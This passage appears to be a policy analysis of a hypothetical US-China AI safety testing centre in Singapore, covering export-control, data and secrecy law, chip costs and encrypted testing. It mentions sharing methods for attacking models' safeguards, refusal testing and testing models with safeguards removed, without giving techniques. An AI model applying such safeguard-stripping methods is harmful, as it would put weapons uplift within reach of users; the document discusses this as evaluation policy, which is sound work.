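Sharing test methods may be riskier than it looks. Evaluators try to find the most a model can do, so they collect tricks that improve its performance. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which began as a simple prompt and is now part of how some models work. If evaluators shared a new trick for hacking tasks at a meeting, a rival's cyber unit could use it the next day.

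Test questions can also help someone who wants a dangerous model. A developer trying to build a better hacking system needs a way to measure progress, and a good set of hacking challenges provides one. The questions may describe real weaknesses too, since testers need to know how a country's water supply works to estimate what AI could do to it.

In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would still have the United States and China exchange methods for attacking models' safeguards on biological and chemical weapons. They compare this to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow worked together on ways to verify arms control and exchanged missile data. They also cite an evaluation which found that China's Kimi K2.5 refuses requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models do.

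Refusal tests are the easiest part of this subject to share, because a tester can see that a model has refused without knowing whether its answer would have worked.

Tests of real weapons knowledge are the hardest for a joint centre to run, because somebody has to mark the answers, and a marking scheme for questions on nuclear weapon design would itself explain how to design one. American law treats such information as secret from the moment anyone writes it down, and separate State Department rules generally prohibit sending military technical data to China. A BIS licence would not override either restriction.

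Each government would therefore have to run its own weapons tests with its own cleared staff. They could exchange one-line verdicts, for instance that a model gives no significant help beyond public sources, but neither side could check the other's. A verdict that a model does give significant help would also reveal to foreign intelligence services which model was most worth stealing.

### Chinese export, data and secrecy law

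China controls technology exports partly through a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. Since 2020 it has restricted personalised recommendation systems and some "interactive interface" technology, including speech recognition. That entry also includes "interactive understanding", which officials could perhaps apply to parts of a chatbot. Chinese lawyers therefore face much the same uncertainty as American ones about which parts of a model the rules cover.

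An exporter of restricted technology needs permission twice. It must get approval, which can take 30 working days, before serious negotiations start, and then a licence, which can take another 15, once it has signed the contract. The rules apply to "economic and technical cooperation" as well as sales, so a Chinese laboratory could not avoid them by donating the technology to a joint centre.

China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers goods and technology with military uses, along with related data. Like the American deemed-export rule, it can apply when a Chinese person or organisation supplies a controlled item to a foreigner inside China.

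Data laws would restrict the material behind test scores more than the scores themselves. Under Chinese rules from March 2024, an organisation needs a government security assessment before it sends abroad personal information about more than a million people, sensitive personal information about more than 10,000 people, or any "important data", a category that officials define. Scores would rarely need an assessment, but a large sample of real conversations with a Chinese chatbot easily could.

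The Data Security Law also forbids giving foreign law-enforcement bodies any data stored in China unless the Chinese government approves. This could conflict with an American licence, since BIS often requires recipients to keep records and allow checks. If the centre had a second office in Beijing, its staff might break Chinese law by handing over records that the American licence required.

China's secrecy law, revised in 2024, protects state secrets and "work secrets", meaning internal government information whose release could cause harm. An official on loan to the centre might not know whether an unpublished evaluation counted as either. Because the penalties for leaking secrets to foreigners are severe, she would probably not discuss it.

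A 2021 Chinese rule on software vulnerabilities could disrupt ordinary testing. It bars people from sharing information about undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker. Suppose a model under test finds a new flaw in a hospital database. A Chinese tester may tell the database's maker, but perhaps not an American colleague. If the maker operates in China, it must report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days. American officials would worry that Chinese intelligence might learn of the flaw before anyone had fixed it.

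Beijing can also open a national security review of almost any handling of data, and its decision is final. No single Chinese office could give a joint centre every permission in advance. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, describes oversight of AI in China as divided among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and others. Many of the best technical experts work in private institutes that cannot compel companies to give access to their models.

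### Three jobs at a centre in Singapore

Suppose, for illustration, that Washington and Beijing opened a centre in Singapore with $60 million a year, half from each government, and 50 staff: 20 Americans, 20 Chinese and 10 Singaporeans. For comparison, Delo puts the annual budget of the American testing centre at $15 million, somewhat above the Associated Press' figure, and UK AISI's at nearly $90 million. At $300,000 a year per employee, staff would cost $15 million of the $60 million.

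| Job | What moves, and to whom | American permission | Chinese permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing an open-weight Chinese model | Public weights, to all staff | Normally none | Normally none for the weights, possibly some for unpublished details |
| Testing a closed American model with its safeguards off | Answers, and perhaps filter designs, to 30 foreign staff | Probably a licence if Commerce applies its June 2026 view | Possibly some for methods and questions that Chinese staff bring |
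| Buying 512 advanced chips | Hardware, from an American seller to Singapore | A licence for the seller | No export licence, but Beijing must agree to spend the money |

The centre could download the weights of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, and test it with public software on rented chips. In most tests, all 50 people could read every answer. An American who wrote new questions would have to check whether they contained controlled technology, but questions about fraud or bad medical advice would not contain any.

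Licensing problems would begin when the centre sought information that was not public. If it asked Moonshot for training records, the company would have to check the request against the catalogue and the data rules. If the model produced a working attack on real software, the vulnerability rule would limit what Chinese staff could pass on.

The political risks are larger. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports that American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models. A ban might stop the 20 Americans from using the models that are easiest to share. China could also limit the supply. Delo reports that Chinese officials have visited laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

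If the centre tested a closed American model, the developer would keep the weights on its own servers in the United States and let the testers send prompts from Singapore. Under BIS's older opinions, this would not by itself be an export. Under the view Commerce took in June 2026, access for the Singaporeans would be an export to Singapore, and access for the Chinese staff would also count as sending the model to China. Commerce could well approve access for the Singaporeans and refuse it for the Chinese staff.

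Removing the safeguards makes the legal position worse under either view. A model without safeguards might output an unpublished method for making a toxin, and that method could be controlled technology even if use of the model is not controlled. The developer can't know in advance which of 5,000 answers will contain controlled technology, so it would need either a licence broad enough to cover the worst answer or an American reviewer to read every answer first. At two minutes an answer, the review would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of one person's work.

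The November rule deleted the control-list entry for closed model weights, according to Holland & Knight. That removed an obvious reason for developers to refuse to share weights, but also the clearest statement of which weights needed a licence. Before sending weights to Singapore, a developer would have to classify them itself or ask BIS. It would probably refuse to send them anyway, because a stolen copy could not be recovered even if the export was licensed.

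A centre would need 512 H200 chips only for ambitious work, such as retraining large models to test how easily their safeguards can be removed. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, the order would cost $20.5 million, more than a third of the annual budget. The seller would need a licence to ship the chips to Singapore because the centre would have no American parent company.

The centre would also have to consider the November rule's limit of 12 million TPP on computing power for Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA cites an estimate that 750 H200s would reach this limit, so 512 would use about 68 per cent of it. Nvidia's newer B200 has roughly 36,000 TPP, so 512 of those would total about 18 million, well above the limit. It is unclear whether the limit applies to a government centre, but a cautious seller might assume that it does.

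Sellers must also get and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns them, according to National Law Review. The joint centre would have to give an American company details of its Chinese users, which a Chinese ministry might object to.

Renting chips would usually be wiser than buying them. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, 512 chips would cost about $11.2 million to rent for a full year, but about $1.1 million if the centre rented them only a tenth of the time. Beijing might also prefer not to spend its half of the money on Nvidia hardware.

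### Testing without a transfer

The two governments could avoid most licences by building on their existing, separate national tests. Each would test its own country's models and share the scores, but would have to trust the other's report.

A trial run on an open-weight model would rule out many honest mistakes. Both teams would first test the same model with the same software, comparing results until their scores agreed, and then use that set-up on their own closed models. Agreement on the open model could not show that a government had told the truth about a closed one, or that it had tested the version on sale.

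Developers already let some outsiders examine sensitive material in secure rooms on company premises, where they can't copy it. A rival government would gain more confidence if its own staff did the testing in such a room. But under the EAR, looking at controlled technology counts as a release even if nothing is copied, so a Chinese tester in a secure room could need the same licence as one at an ordinary desk.

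Encrypted testing could deal with that objection, because nobody would see the secrets. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read. The developer would load its model there in encrypted form, and the foreign tester would load her questions. The chip would confirm to both sides that it was running the agreed software, run the model on the questions, and release only the score.

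Bucknall and colleagues report early experiments suggesting that such set-ups can keep test data private. There are no public reports of rival governments using one. If the chips stayed in the United States, the weights would not leave the country and no foreigner would read an answer, so the case for needing a licence would be weak, though BIS has not said whether it agrees.

The practical objections are stronger. Beijing would have to trust an American chip's confirmation that the test was genuine. Researchers have found ways to break into sealed memory, and a government would have the means and motive to look for more. The sealed area would also have to contain a second model to mark free-text answers. In the international network's joint tests, models' marks often differed from people's. Multiple-choice questions would avoid this problem, but they are a poor test of whether a model can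 carry out a cyberattack.

A mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof might one day remove the need to trust the chip. It lets a developer prove that a particular model produced a particular result without revealing the model. For now, it takes far too much computing power for routine tests of the largest models.

The EAR's exclusion for standards work is already available for developing common test methods. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Biden administration introduced exemptions of this kind so that American companies could sit on standards committees with Chinese ones. Qualifying technology falls outside the EAR, so even an organisation on the Entity List can receive it. That could let the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence help write a test for jailbreaks.

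The exclusion is too narrow to allow a joint test of a closed model. There is also a political objection, since Bucknall and colleagues describe cases in which Chinese organisations promoted international standards that favoured them. They consider these cases exceptions, however, and think the main standards bodies still work well.

A licence exception written for the centre would go furthest. It would be new for AI testing, but the EAR already have exceptions that let exporters supply the IAEA for nuclear safeguards and international inspectors for chemical weapons checks. BIS could name the centre and its staff, cap the number of chips, list the models each developer had agreed to open, and require a log of every session. Developers could then plan a test without applying for a new licence for each model.

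American opponents would have a serious argument against the exception, because a Chinese tester could not promise to keep an American secret from her own government. Chinese law requires citizens and organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. The exception would be much easier to defend if it covered only scores, chips and lightly controlled methods, and excluded access to models with their safeguards off.

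The exemption might not last either. The AI Diffusion Rule created exceptions for close allies and for small orders of chips, and the November rule deleted both before BIS had enforced the system they belonged to. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing to let any test already under way finish, as approved projects could under the clean energy centre's rules. Beijing would need to match the exemption in its own catalogue and its rule on software flaws, or American staff could share findings that their Chinese colleagues could not.
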